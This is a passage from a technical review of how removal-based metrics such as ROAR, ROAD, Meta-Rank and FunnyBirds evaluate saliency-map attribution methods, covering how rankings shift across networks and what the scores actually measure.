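They also tested the metrics on logistic regression, a simple model whose coefficients show how it uses each feature. They correlated each metric's scores with the overlap between a map's top features and the model's true top features. For GOAR, the correlation was 0.97 on census records, 0.95 on credit applications and 0.66 on artificial data. For ROAR, it was −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87, so maps that agreed better with the coefficients tended to get worse scores.

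But the comparison probably favours GOAR. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so gradient maps are correct by definition in this test. Subtracting a gradient is also the most direct way to change a model's output, so GOAR should score gradients highly too. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures, where the correct maps aren't known, ROAR and ROAD rated every method worse than random, while GOAR separated the methods clearly and put gradients and SmoothGrad first.

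GOAR also depends heavily on the diffusion model. Without it, every method scored worse than random, because the new network learned to recognise the pattern that the tester had subtracted. Park and colleagues note that the diffusion model may fail to clean up smooth patterns. A smooth map could then leave a trace that reveals the class and score worse as a result, which is the reverse of ROAR's bias. Yi Cai and colleagues object more generally that a generative model gives the tester less precise control over what changes in the picture.

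## Rankings across architectures, datasets and training (2024)

Even with a fixed metric, the ranking of attribution methods can change with the model they explain. Duan, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 2024 conference paper *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Of the 15 earlier studies whose settings they listed, none had used more than three networks, and only three had examined consistency.

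### The Meta-Rank benchmark

The Meta-Rank benchmark covers eight attribution methods: gradient maps, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution, LRP, DeepLift and Guided Grad-CAM. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, which gives fine detail inside the coarse region that Grad-CAM highlights.

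The six networks are all convolutional: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2 and DenseNet-121. The four datasets are ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (photographs of scenes) and RESISC45 (aerial and satellite pictures). Duan and colleagues tested 13 of the 24 possible pairs of network and dataset, each with MoRF and LeRF, which gave 26 test cases. In each case they removed a growing share of the pixels, tracked the network's accuracy and ranked the eight methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

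For the main comparison they used ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 on each of RESISC45, Food-101 and ImageNet. They changed one thing at a time and called two rankings strongly correlated if Spearman's coefficient was above 0.8:

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between networks were for ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one in each removal order.

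The threshold is strict. With eight methods, swapping the first and the fourth lowers the correlation to 0.79 even if the other six keep their places, so some of the rankings that failed it may have been fairly similar. Two unrelated rankings of eight would pass only about 1 percent of the time, so the seven strong correlations are more than chance would produce. The rankings are somewhat similar across networks, but not enough to pick the best method for one network from results on another.

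Some methods ranked very differently depending on the architecture or dataset. On ImageNet with MoRF, LRP was the worst method for Inception-v4 but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation did very well for VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101. Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM performed about equally for ResNet-18 on Food-101 but very differently for VGG-19.

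Duan and colleagues trained the RESISC45 and Food-101 networks themselves but downloaded the ImageNet ones. Comparing Food-101 with ImageNet therefore means changing both the images and the training recipe, and some of the disagreement may come from the recipe.

### ROAD on four test cases

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD's fill to bring the two removal orders closer together, and tested one network on each of two datasets. Duan and colleagues tested ROAD on four randomly chosen cases: ResNet-18 on RESISC45 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each in both orders. None of the six pairwise correlations between these cases was strong.

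This test is harder than the one ROAD was built for, because only two of the six comparisons change the removal order alone. The other four change the network and the dataset together, and nothing in ROAD's design would make rankings agree across networks. ROAD's original results would also have failed, since the correlation of 0.58 between its two removal orders on CIFAR-10 is in Duan and colleagues' lowest category, below 0.6. The experiment does show that a ROAD ranking from one model poorly predicts the ranking from another.

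### Class activation maps on VGG and ResNet

Rankings can be more stable within one family of methods. Englebert and colleagues scored eleven kinds of class activation map on the same 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks. These are six of them:

| Method | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-CAM, combined version | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
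| Zoom-CAM | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Score-CAM | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| SS-CAM | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Poly-CAM is the researchers' own method. Like Zoom-CAM and Layer-CAM, it combines several layers of the network to get a sharper map. SS-CAM is a smoothed version of Score-CAM.

Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between the two networks is about 0.84 for deletion and 0.76 for insertion. They agree mostly at the top and bottom of the table, where the methods that combine layers usually lead and SS-CAM is always last. In the middle, five methods tie at 0.65 on ResNet50 insertion, and rounding to two decimals hides any order among them.

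It is less clear whether Grad-CAM or Score-CAM is better. The two are nearly equal in Englebert and colleagues' results, but *IS-CAM* (2020), which also used 2,000 images, put Score-CAM ahead on both tests. Score-CAM scored 48.2 percent on insertion and 9.9 percent on deletion, compared with 45.3 and 11.3 percent for Grad-CAM. Using ADCC, Poppi and colleagues found that Score-CAM did well on VGG and ResNet networks, while Grad-CAM came first on ResNeXt.

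The scores also differ too much between papers to merge into one table. Grad-CAM's deletion score is 0.11 in *IS-CAM* and 0.18 or 0.31 in Englebert and colleagues' paper, depending on the network.

### Checkpoints and random seeds

Rankings hardly changed during a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 of its training on RESISC45 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). In both removal orders, the rankings at epochs 100 and 150 each differed from the final one by a single change, and the ranking at epoch 50 differed slightly more.

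This is a mild test, because the network changes little late in training. Duan and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, along a cosine curve. If the curve covered all 200 epochs, the rate had fallen to about 15 percent of its starting value by epoch 150. The four checkpoints also come from one run, so they share the same random starting weights and order of training images.

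Methods can keep the same ranking while their scores change. For example, three methods might have areas of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 at epoch 50 and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 at epoch 200. Comparing a new method's score with a published one therefore still requires knowing how long each network trained.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for their patch test with five random seeds on a ResNet-50. The resulting rankings of attribution methods had pairwise correlations of at least 0.996, but all five networks started from the same trained weights. Training the same architecture several times from scratch would be a better check, because it would show how much rankings vary when the architecture stays the same. Without that figure, the disagreements between architectures are hard to judge.

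### One architecture, two training recipes

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. One is the standard version from a widely used software library. The other was trained with a newer recipe that uses heavy augmentation, or many altered copies of the training pictures.

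Blücher and colleagues removed random parts of ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with the mean colour. The standard network's confidence in the original class soon fell, while that of the network trained with augmentation stayed high even when most of the picture was missing. They conclude that augmentation had trained the second network to ignore plain patches and use whatever was left.

The same grey patch therefore acts almost like missing information for one network but seriously disturbs the other. A map could be equally faithful to both networks and still get very different deletion scores. Blücher and colleagues add that people cannot judge by eye whether a fill is suitable, because its effect depends on what the network has learned.

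### Pruning and adversarial training

*Smaller is Better* reports that pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, makes saliency maps more faithful. The experiment compared networks that had 10 to 20 percent of their weights pruned with normally trained networks and with networks trained on pictures altered slightly to fool them (adversarial training). The task was to recognise traffic signs, and the metric was ROAD with the most relevant pixels removed first.

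The results depended on the dataset and the network:

| Network and dataset | Result for gradient maps |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, American signs (LISA) | Accuracy fell faster for nearly all pruned networks than for the other two kinds |
| VGG-16, German signs (GTSRB) | Normal and pruned networks overlapped; the adversarial one had the worst result |
| ResNet-18, American signs | The adversarial network fell fastest until half the pixels were gone, then the pruned ones; the normal network barely fell |

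The results on the German signs do not support the general claim about pruning. Mild adversarial training gave no benefit in either VGG-16 result. Stronger adversarial training improved the ROAD result on the American signs, but it lowered the network's accuracy from 97 to 93 percent, and the pruned networks still did better.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that each curve belongs to a different network. A pruned network has less spare capacity and may lose accuracy faster no matter which pixels the tester removes. The nearly flat curve for the normal ResNet-18 could mean that its maps are poor, as *Smaller is Better* concludes, or that the network stays accurate under ROAD's smooth fill. The curves compare networks for one attribution method at a time, so they don't show whether pruning changes which method is best.

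Pruning can also change the maps themselves, according to a separate experiment by Tan described in *Smaller is Better*. Tan removed the least important neurons from trained networks without changing the networks' predictions, but the explanations could still collapse.

### Separating the network from the map

Comparing a map with a random removal order helps to show whether a good score comes from the map or from a fragile network. Suppose that removing pixels at random gives an area under the curve of 0.60 on network A and 0.35 on network B. In MoRF, where lower is better, a map scores 0.45 on A and 0.30 on B. The raw score is better on B, but the map beats the random order by 0.15 on A and by only 0.05 on B.

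Blücher and colleagues build their analysis on this baseline. Let $R$ be the average area for random orders, and $A_{\text{MoRF}}$ and $A_{\text{LeRF}}$ the areas for a map. The map's gains over chance are

$$G_{\text{MoRF}} = R - A_{\text{MoRF}} \qquad G_{\text{LeRF}} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - R$$

An area lies between 0 and 1, so the first gain is at most $R$ and the second at most $1 - R$. If a network fails when even a small part of the input is removed, $R$ is close to 0, so every map scores well in MoRF and the test barely separates them. If the network still works with almost any part removed, $R$ is close to 1 and LeRF has the same problem.

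Blücher and colleagues checked this on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four sizes of removed patch and the two ResNet-50 networks. The differences between methods grew with $R$ in MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with $R$ in LeRF (−0.92). The fill had the largest effect on $R$, with a typical spread of 0.188, followed by patch size (0.074) and the choice of network (0.055).

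The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings in MoRF and 23 in LeRF. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick the set-up in which it did best.

Their remedy is to add the two gains, which they call the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

$$\text{SRG} = G_{\text{MoRF}} + G_{\text{LeRF}} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

Cancelling out the baseline reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups fell from 0.011 in MoRF and 0.013 in LeRF to 0.0005.

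SRG is essentially the same subtraction that Englebert and colleagues made with insertion and deletion. Blücher and colleagues give a better reason for the subtraction, which is that each order is informative where the other is not. The stability of the ranking across the 40 set-ups is not evidence that it is correct, because a bias that affects all of them would also make the rankings agree.

### Networks with the fill problem removed

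Hesse and colleagues come closest to comparing networks without the effect of the fill, because they fine-tune each network to handle missing patches. Their score is a rank correlation, so a network gains no advantage just by being more confident, because doubling every drop in its class score leaves the order of the drops unchanged.

The scores still differed greatly between architectures. Compared with ResNet-50, most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 and lower on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most also fell when the layers were wider. Every method scored higher when the network had no batch normalisation. But the order of the methods stayed "fairly stable" across the three architectures.

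This suggests that much of the disagreement in the Meta-Rank experiment comes from networks reacting differently to the same fill. The evidence is indirect because the two experiments differ in other ways: Hesse and colleagues used one dataset, removed large patches instead of pixels, and tested many methods from the same families. For a ResNet-50, their rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so the fill problem changed the order only moderately for that network. A direct test would fine-tune Duan and colleagues' nine networks on randomly masked pictures and count the strong correlations again.

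The quality of attribution methods probably also varies between networks. Muzellec and colleagues traced a checkerboard pattern in gradient maps to max-pooling layers, and VGG-19 has five of these while a ResNet has one. Guided Backpropagation's rule applies to units that turn negative values into zero, so it does not carry over directly to EfficientNet, which uses smoother units. Even in Hesse and colleagues' results, the top-scoring method varied. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to lead on networks where scores were high, and a version of Integrated Gradients that uses an image of random pixel values as its baseline led where scores were low.

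Scores may decline with depth partly because the patches become harder to rank, as well as because the maps get worse. After fine-tuning, blanking the most damaging patch lowered accuracy by about 27 points for ResNet-18 and about 21 for ResNet-152. If single patches matter less to a deep network, the accuracy drops from different patches may be closer together, which makes them harder for any map to rank.

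### The Meta-Rank score

Duan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by pooling all 26 cases into one leaderboard. For two methods $p$ and $q$, they count the share of cases $P_{pq}$ in which $p$ ranks above $q$, and convert it to log odds. Each method gets a score $\kappa$, chosen so that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

If $p$ beats $q$ in 20 of the 26 cases, the share is 0.77 and the log odds are $\log(20/6)$, or 1.2.

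Eight methods give 28 such equations, which are usually inconsistent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 20 cases. The first two results imply that A leads C by 2.4, but the third implies a lead of 1.2. The scores can therefore only be a best fit, which by least squares is 0.8 for A, 0 for B and −0.8 for C.

The formula also gives infinite log odds when one method wins every case. This probably happened with deconvolution, which came last with −3.97, while the top method scored 2.32. A split of 25 to 1 gives log odds of only 3.2, so a gap of 6.3 suggests that the calculation replaced some infinite values with a large number. Deconvolution's last place is clear, but the size of the gap depends on that number.

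Input×Gradient ranks first, 0.25 ahead of Integrated Gradients. That lead corresponds to winning 56 percent of cases, or 14 or 15 of 26, which is too small a margin to tell which method is better.

### Input×Gradient in first and last place

The leaderboard conflicts with other benchmarks from the same year. The table sets it beside SRG on the standard ResNet-50 and Hesse and colleagues' patch test on a ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column:

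| Method | Meta-Rank | SRG | Patch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 | – | – |
| Gradient | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| LRP | −0.22 | 0.35 | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 | – | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | – | – |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 | – | – |

Meta-Rank and SRG rank their four shared methods in exactly opposite orders. Duan and colleagues suggest that multiplying by the input makes the maps more stable under perturbation, but that would not explain the poor results elsewhere.

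The size of the removed parts is a more likely cause. Duan and colleagues removed individual pixels. The SRG figures come from photographs cut into 25 pieces, each scored by the average of its pixels. Hesse and colleagues summed the scores in each of 16 patches. In Input×Gradient maps, nearby pixels often have scores of opposite sign, which cancel when summed or averaged. When Blücher and colleagues used absolute scores, Input×Gradient rose from 0.05 to 0.19. But gradient maps also beat Integrated Gradients when the photographs were cut into 5,000 pieces of about ten pixels each, so cancellation over large areas cannot be the whole explanation.

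Another part may be how quickly the output falls at the start. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) removed pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in the orders given by three methods. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off. The review compares this early fall to an adversarial example, a small change that makes a network misclassify an image while most of the evidence is still there. LRP did not show this effect. A method with this pattern can score well in MoRF without having found most of what the network uses.

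The ranking also depends on whether the tester updates the map during the test. Testers normally compute the map once, on the intact image. When Hesse and colleagues did this in their version of the deletion test, Input×Gradient scored worst of 19 methods. When they computed a new map after every removal, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored best. These maps seem to describe the network well near the image they were computed for, but badly once much of it is gone.

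### Bias that pooling cannot remove

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that replacing pixels biases the scores, and expect a more diverse set of test cases to neutralise the bias. That works for errors that differ from case to case. If a fill happens to favour LRP on one network and hurt it on another, the two errors partly cancel. An error that favours the same method everywhere does not cancel. In symbols, the measured difference between two methods in case $c$ is

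$$d_c = t_c + b + e_c$$

where $t_c$ is the true difference, $b$ the shared bias and $e_c$ an error particular to that case. Averaging over many cases shrinks the contribution of $e_c$ towards zero and leaves $b$ as it was.

Suppose gradient maps are slightly more faithful than Input×Gradient in all 26 cases, but removing single pixels favors Input×Gradient enough that it scores better in 20 of them. Input×Gradient then leads by 1.2 in Meta-Rank. With 260 similar cases, it would still lead by about 1.2, and the wrong result would look more certain.

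Using both removal orders cancels some biases but not others. For example, removing scattered pixels damages a photograph quickly, which helps a speckled map in MoRF and hurts it in LeRF. But in a linear model, Input×Gradient equals the change in output when the tester sets a pixel to zero, so with a zero fill it is the best possible map in both orders. Some of that advantage may remain in deep networks, although they are not linear.

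All 26 cases remove individual pixels from the input of a convolutional network. The mix is also uneven, since 10 cases use RESISC45 and 8 use ResNet-18. Adding tests with large patches, other fills and transformers would make shared biases less likely, although the result would then depend on how many tests of each kind were in the pool.

Pooling also discards information that users need. Guided Backpropagation ranks sixth overall, but its result was strong for VGG-19 on ImageNet and weak on Food-101. Someone explaining a particular network would learn more from running several metrics on it, with a random order for comparison, than from a method's place on the leaderboard.

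## Whether removal scores measure a model's rationale

A removal metric could rank attribution methods in the same order on every network and dataset and still measure something other than the model's rationale. Mumuni and Mumuni conclude in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that removal metrics fail to capture a model's true reasoning. How far they are right depends on what "reasoning" means.

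### Two meanings of "rationale"

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They add that researchers have no standard account of that process, so each group builds its own definition into its tests. Sarpong and Commey list several nonequivalent definitions. Under one, a map is faithful if its scores add up to the change in the model's output, a test that Integrated Gradients passes by construction.

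A model's rationale can mean the inputs that its output depends on, or it can mean the way the network computes the output.

The case for dependence is mainly practical. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has more cancer cases and prints a small timestamp on its images, so the classifier may learn to use the timestamp. A doctor can check this by erasing the timestamp and running the classifier again, without knowing how it works internally. A saliency map also has only one number per pixel, far too little to describe a computation with millions of steps. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, point out that the network is already a perfect description of its own causal structure. People cannot understand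 that description, so an explanation has to be a simplified approximation.

The case for computation is that the same output can come about in different ways, and the difference can matter. Let $t$ be 1 if an X-ray has a timestamp and 0 if not, and let $d$ be 1 if it shows a tumour and 0 if not. Here are two networks that detect cancer:

$$f = \min(1,\ t + d) \qquad g = t + (1-t)\,d$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 1 if the image contains a timestamp, a tumour or both, and 0 otherwise. But $f$ adds up the evidence, while $g$ multiplies the tumour evidence by $1-t$, which is zero whenever there is a timestamp. On an image with both, the tumour contributes to $f$'s result but not to $g$'s.

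An engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know whether it is $f$ or $g$. Cutting the connection that adds $t$ turns $f$ into $d$, a correct tumour detector, but turns $g$ into $(1-t)d$, which misses every tumour on an image with a timestamp.

### Networks with the same outputs

Deletion, insertion, average drop, average increase and ROAD depend only on the map and the model's outputs for the original and altered images. The two networks above have the same outputs whatever the tester removes, so a map gets the same score on both, even if it describes only one of them correctly. For example, a map that marks only the timestamp is correct for $g$ but leaves out half of what $f$ used.

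The ROAR score depends even less on the explained model, because the tester never runs that model again once the maps exist. For a fixed set of maps, the score would be the same even if the model had different outputs or random weights. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also shows that maps with less information about the model can score better.

Whether this is a fault depends on the meaning of "rationale". If it means dependence, $f$ and $g$ have the same rationale and should get the same scores. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, but do not defend, a similar premise behind many faithfulness tests, which they call the Model Assumption. Under this assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an attribution method that gives different maps for $f$ and $g$ would be unfaithful. If "rationale" means computation, $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample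 to the Model Assumption.

The argument holds only if the two networks also give equal outputs on altered images. Two networks may agree on every ordinary photograph but give different outputs when a patch is replaced with grey, so their removal scores can differ. Attention masking is another exception, because it changes the computation inside a transformer instead of the pixels. Two transformers with the same output for every complete image could still give different outputs when the tester masks a patch.

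### When either of two features is enough

Even a model's dependence on a feature is hard to measure if either of two features alone can produce the same output. Zhou and colleagues note that whichever one the tester removes first will look useless, because the output won't change.

Suppose an X-ray consists of a timestamp, a tumour and an irrelevant background, and the tester removes or inserts one part at a time. With the same averaging as in the four-patch example, $f$ and $g$ both give these areas:

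| Order in the map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, tumour, background | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Timestamp, background, tumour | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Background, timestamp, tumour | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Deletion gives the best score to the map that ranks both features above the background, because the output falls only after both are removed. Insertion cannot show whether the map found the second feature, since the first alone brings the output to 1. A test that removes only one part from the intact image does worst, because the output stays at 1 whichever part is removed, so the timestamp and the tumour look as irrelevant as the background. A deletion test that stops after the first part has the same problem.

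It is also unclear what the correct map would be, since either feature is sufficient for the output and neither is necessary. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, which seems fair for $f$ but credits $g$ with using the tumour, which had no effect on $g$'s computation. Deletion may also penalise the map that describes $g$ best. That map would score the tumour no higher than the background, and if the background were deleted before the tumour, the deletion score would be 0.83.

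Jacovi and Goldberg describe another common premise, the Prediction Assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Network $g$ also violates this assumption. When the tester erases the timestamp, the output stays at 1, but the network now computes it from the tumour.

Dependence can be ambiguous even with a single input. Take $h(x) = x$ and $k(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 for both. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises $h$ and lowers $k$. Replacing $x$ with 0 reduces both outputs to 0. Replacing it with 0.5 halves $h$ but leaves $k$ at 1, so a tester using 0.5 would conclude that $k$ does not depend on $x$.

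*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) studies attribution methods that are linear and whose scores add up to the change in output. It proves that, for these methods, infinitely many pairs of models have the same attribution but behave in arbitrarily different ways when the input changes.

### What altered images can reveal

Mumuni and Mumuni base their conclusion mainly on distribution shift, arguing that a network's behaviour on altered images may not reflect how it processed the originals. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) makes the same point about text, that a model probably does not process a sentence with missing words the way it processes the full sentence. The objection is strongest for models like $g$, which switch to other evidence when the first piece is removed.

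A controlled change is still evidence of what the model relies on, because the weights stay the same and only the marked region changes. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the output depended on what was in that region, at least compared with the fill. The drop may come from the missing evidence or from the fill's odd appearance. To separate these causes, a tester can put the same fill over random regions of the same size and shape. If only the marked region causes a large drop, the fill alone is unlikely to explain it. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the region in the original image and other evidence once it was covered.

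The survey's conclusion is therefore correct for computation but too strong for dependence. Mumuni and Mumuni also cite two findings about attribution methods rather than metrics. Nie and colleagues found that an adversarial attack could change the predicted class without changing the Guided Backpropagation map, and Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps hardly depend on the network's weights. These findings are reasons to distrust the maps, but they count against removal metrics only if the metrics give such maps good scores.

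### Randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights and compared the saliency maps from before and after. They randomised the weights all at once, one layer after another, or in only one layer. For the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it has to change when the weights do. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

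*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or training data, although both had done very well on other metrics. Removal metrics do not reliably detect this problem. ROAR ranked Guided Backpropagation below a random order at most removal levels, but Magnitude Aligned Scoring consistently ranked it above plain gradients and a variant of Integrated Gradients.

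The randomisation results also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed because they highlighted the relevant object and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When a picture has only one prominent object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both show its outline, which makes the test harder to interpret.

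Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did. But the test works on any trained network, so its results apply directly to ordinary models. It could also be used to check a removal metric. A sound metric, computed on the trained network, should score maps from the randomised network much lower than the trained network's own maps.

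### Pictures that cannot affect the output

The DiFull test in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* guarantees that some parts of the input are irrelevant. Rao, Böhle and Schiele put four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, but passed each one through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. The score for one photograph's class therefore cannot depend on the other three, and any importance a map gives them is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

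The test measures the share of a map's positive scores that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for VGG11 and ResNet-18, using photographs that the networks classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

Gradient maps, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were all nearly perfect. The test is easy for these methods because the disconnected photographs have a gradient of exactly zero. Sliding-window occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE did poorly because its random masks often reveal irrelevant pixels together with relevant ones, which raises the importance scores of both.

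Rao and colleagues did not run any removal metrics, but their DiFull results can be compared indirectly with the first published deletion and insertion scores. RISE beat the sliding window on both deletion and insertion, for both networks tested, but did worse than it on DiFull. The two experiments used different networks, and RISE had only 1,000 masks in the DiFull experiment, which may have made its maps noisier. Still, good deletion and insertion scores evidently do not guarantee that a method leaves irrelevant regions unmarked.

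The result only partly applies to ordinary models, which have no disconnected regions. Two dogs in the same photograph may both contribute to an ordinary model's "dog" score. DiFull can prove that a map is wrong, but it cannot show which pixels matter within the correct photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planted features

Zhou and colleagues instead trained models that had to rely on a planted feature. They collected 1,200 photographs for each of several bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks to tell two species apart. Before training, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the photographs that now had the positive label by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue.

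With $r = 0.5$, the labels have nothing to do with the birds, so a network that ignores the alteration should get only half of them right. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 percent of them reached more than 95 percent accuracy. Nearly all of a map's score for such a network should fall in the region where the alteration can occur. They measured this share as

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

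where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the region. They used the same region for unaltered photographs, because a missing watermark is also evidence.

Gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) all fell short. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69 percent of its score in the region when the region covered 40 percent of the image. Maps usually highlighted a watermark more readily than the absence of one. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share of the score in the region rose only slightly or erratically during training, although the networks must have relied more on the alteration as their accuracy improved.

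The known answer is less exact when the birds are also informative. For a nearly perfect network, the Shapley value only requires the alteration's share to be at least $1.5 - r$, so at $r = 0.8$ any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable. Many maps did not meet even this looser standard.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) presented a dataset and models meant to have known relative feature importance. Zhou and colleagues object that a model classifying backgrounds can ignore an object that correlates with the label, because the background is enough to predict the label. Randomising the labels avoids this problem.

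Zhou and colleagues tested attribution methods but did not check whether deletion or ROAD would have ranked SHAP highest. Their networks would suit such a check well, although a watermark that alone determines the label is an easier case than the many weak cues in an ordinary photograph. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, researchers train a similar model that must use a known feature and check whether the chosen method finds it.

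### FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds comes closest to testing removal without distribution shift. It contains 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 computer-generated bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from half of the training images and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. Images of birds with missing parts are therefore within the network's training distribution.

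They used several scores. The preservation check keeps only the parts that a map marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The deletion check removes those parts and counts how often it changes. A third score removes one part at a time and compares the fall in the class score with the importance that the map gave the part. Hesse and colleagues rescaled this comparison to run from 0 to 1. Here it is as an ordinary rank correlation, with higher values better in every column:

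| Method | VGG16, keep | VGG16, remove | VGG16, correlation | ViT-B/16, keep | ViT-B/16, remove | ViT-B/16, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
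| Input×Gradient | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Integrated Gradients with absolute scores did best on both the keep and remove checks, but Grad-CAM and RISE were better at ranking the parts by their individual effects. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the check even when the training distribution includes missing parts, so distribution shift cannot be the only reason removal metrics disagree. On ResNet-50, none of the five correlations was above 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods often find the important areas but give little information about their relative importance, or that a saliency map may be too simple a description of the model.

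Removing one part at a time has the either-feature problem, because the other four parts may still be enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues concede that this score treats the parts as if the network processed them separately. To allow for redundancy, they added a check that accepts any set of parts sufficient to identify the species.

Most of the "correct" answers in FunnyBirds come from removing parts, so when Domeniconi and colleagues found that ROAD agreed with FunnyBirds better than average drop did, they were comparing a removal metric with another removal test. Their result is useful evidence about what the network's output depends on, since the FunnyBirds test avoids unfamiliar fills, but it does not show whether ROAD captures how the network computes that output. The simple cartoon birds also differ from natural photographs, and their small parts may put coarse maps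 at a disadvantage. Hesse and colleagues advise using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

### Real explanations against random ones

Zhao and Aletras tested the metrics themselves on text. Comprehensiveness removes the words with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls, much like deletion. Sufficiency keeps only those words and measures how much of that confidence remains, much like insertion. For each text, they compared a real explanation with random scores and counted how often the real one scored higher on the metric. Chan and colleagues, who devised this measure, call it diagnosticity.

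They used five attribution methods and four tasks, including film reviews and biomedical abstracts. Diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, so both metrics scored the real explanation higher than the random one less than half the time. Ties may account for part of this, because a tie does not count as a success. Both metrics treat a rise in confidence as no change, so a real and a random explanation can get the same score.

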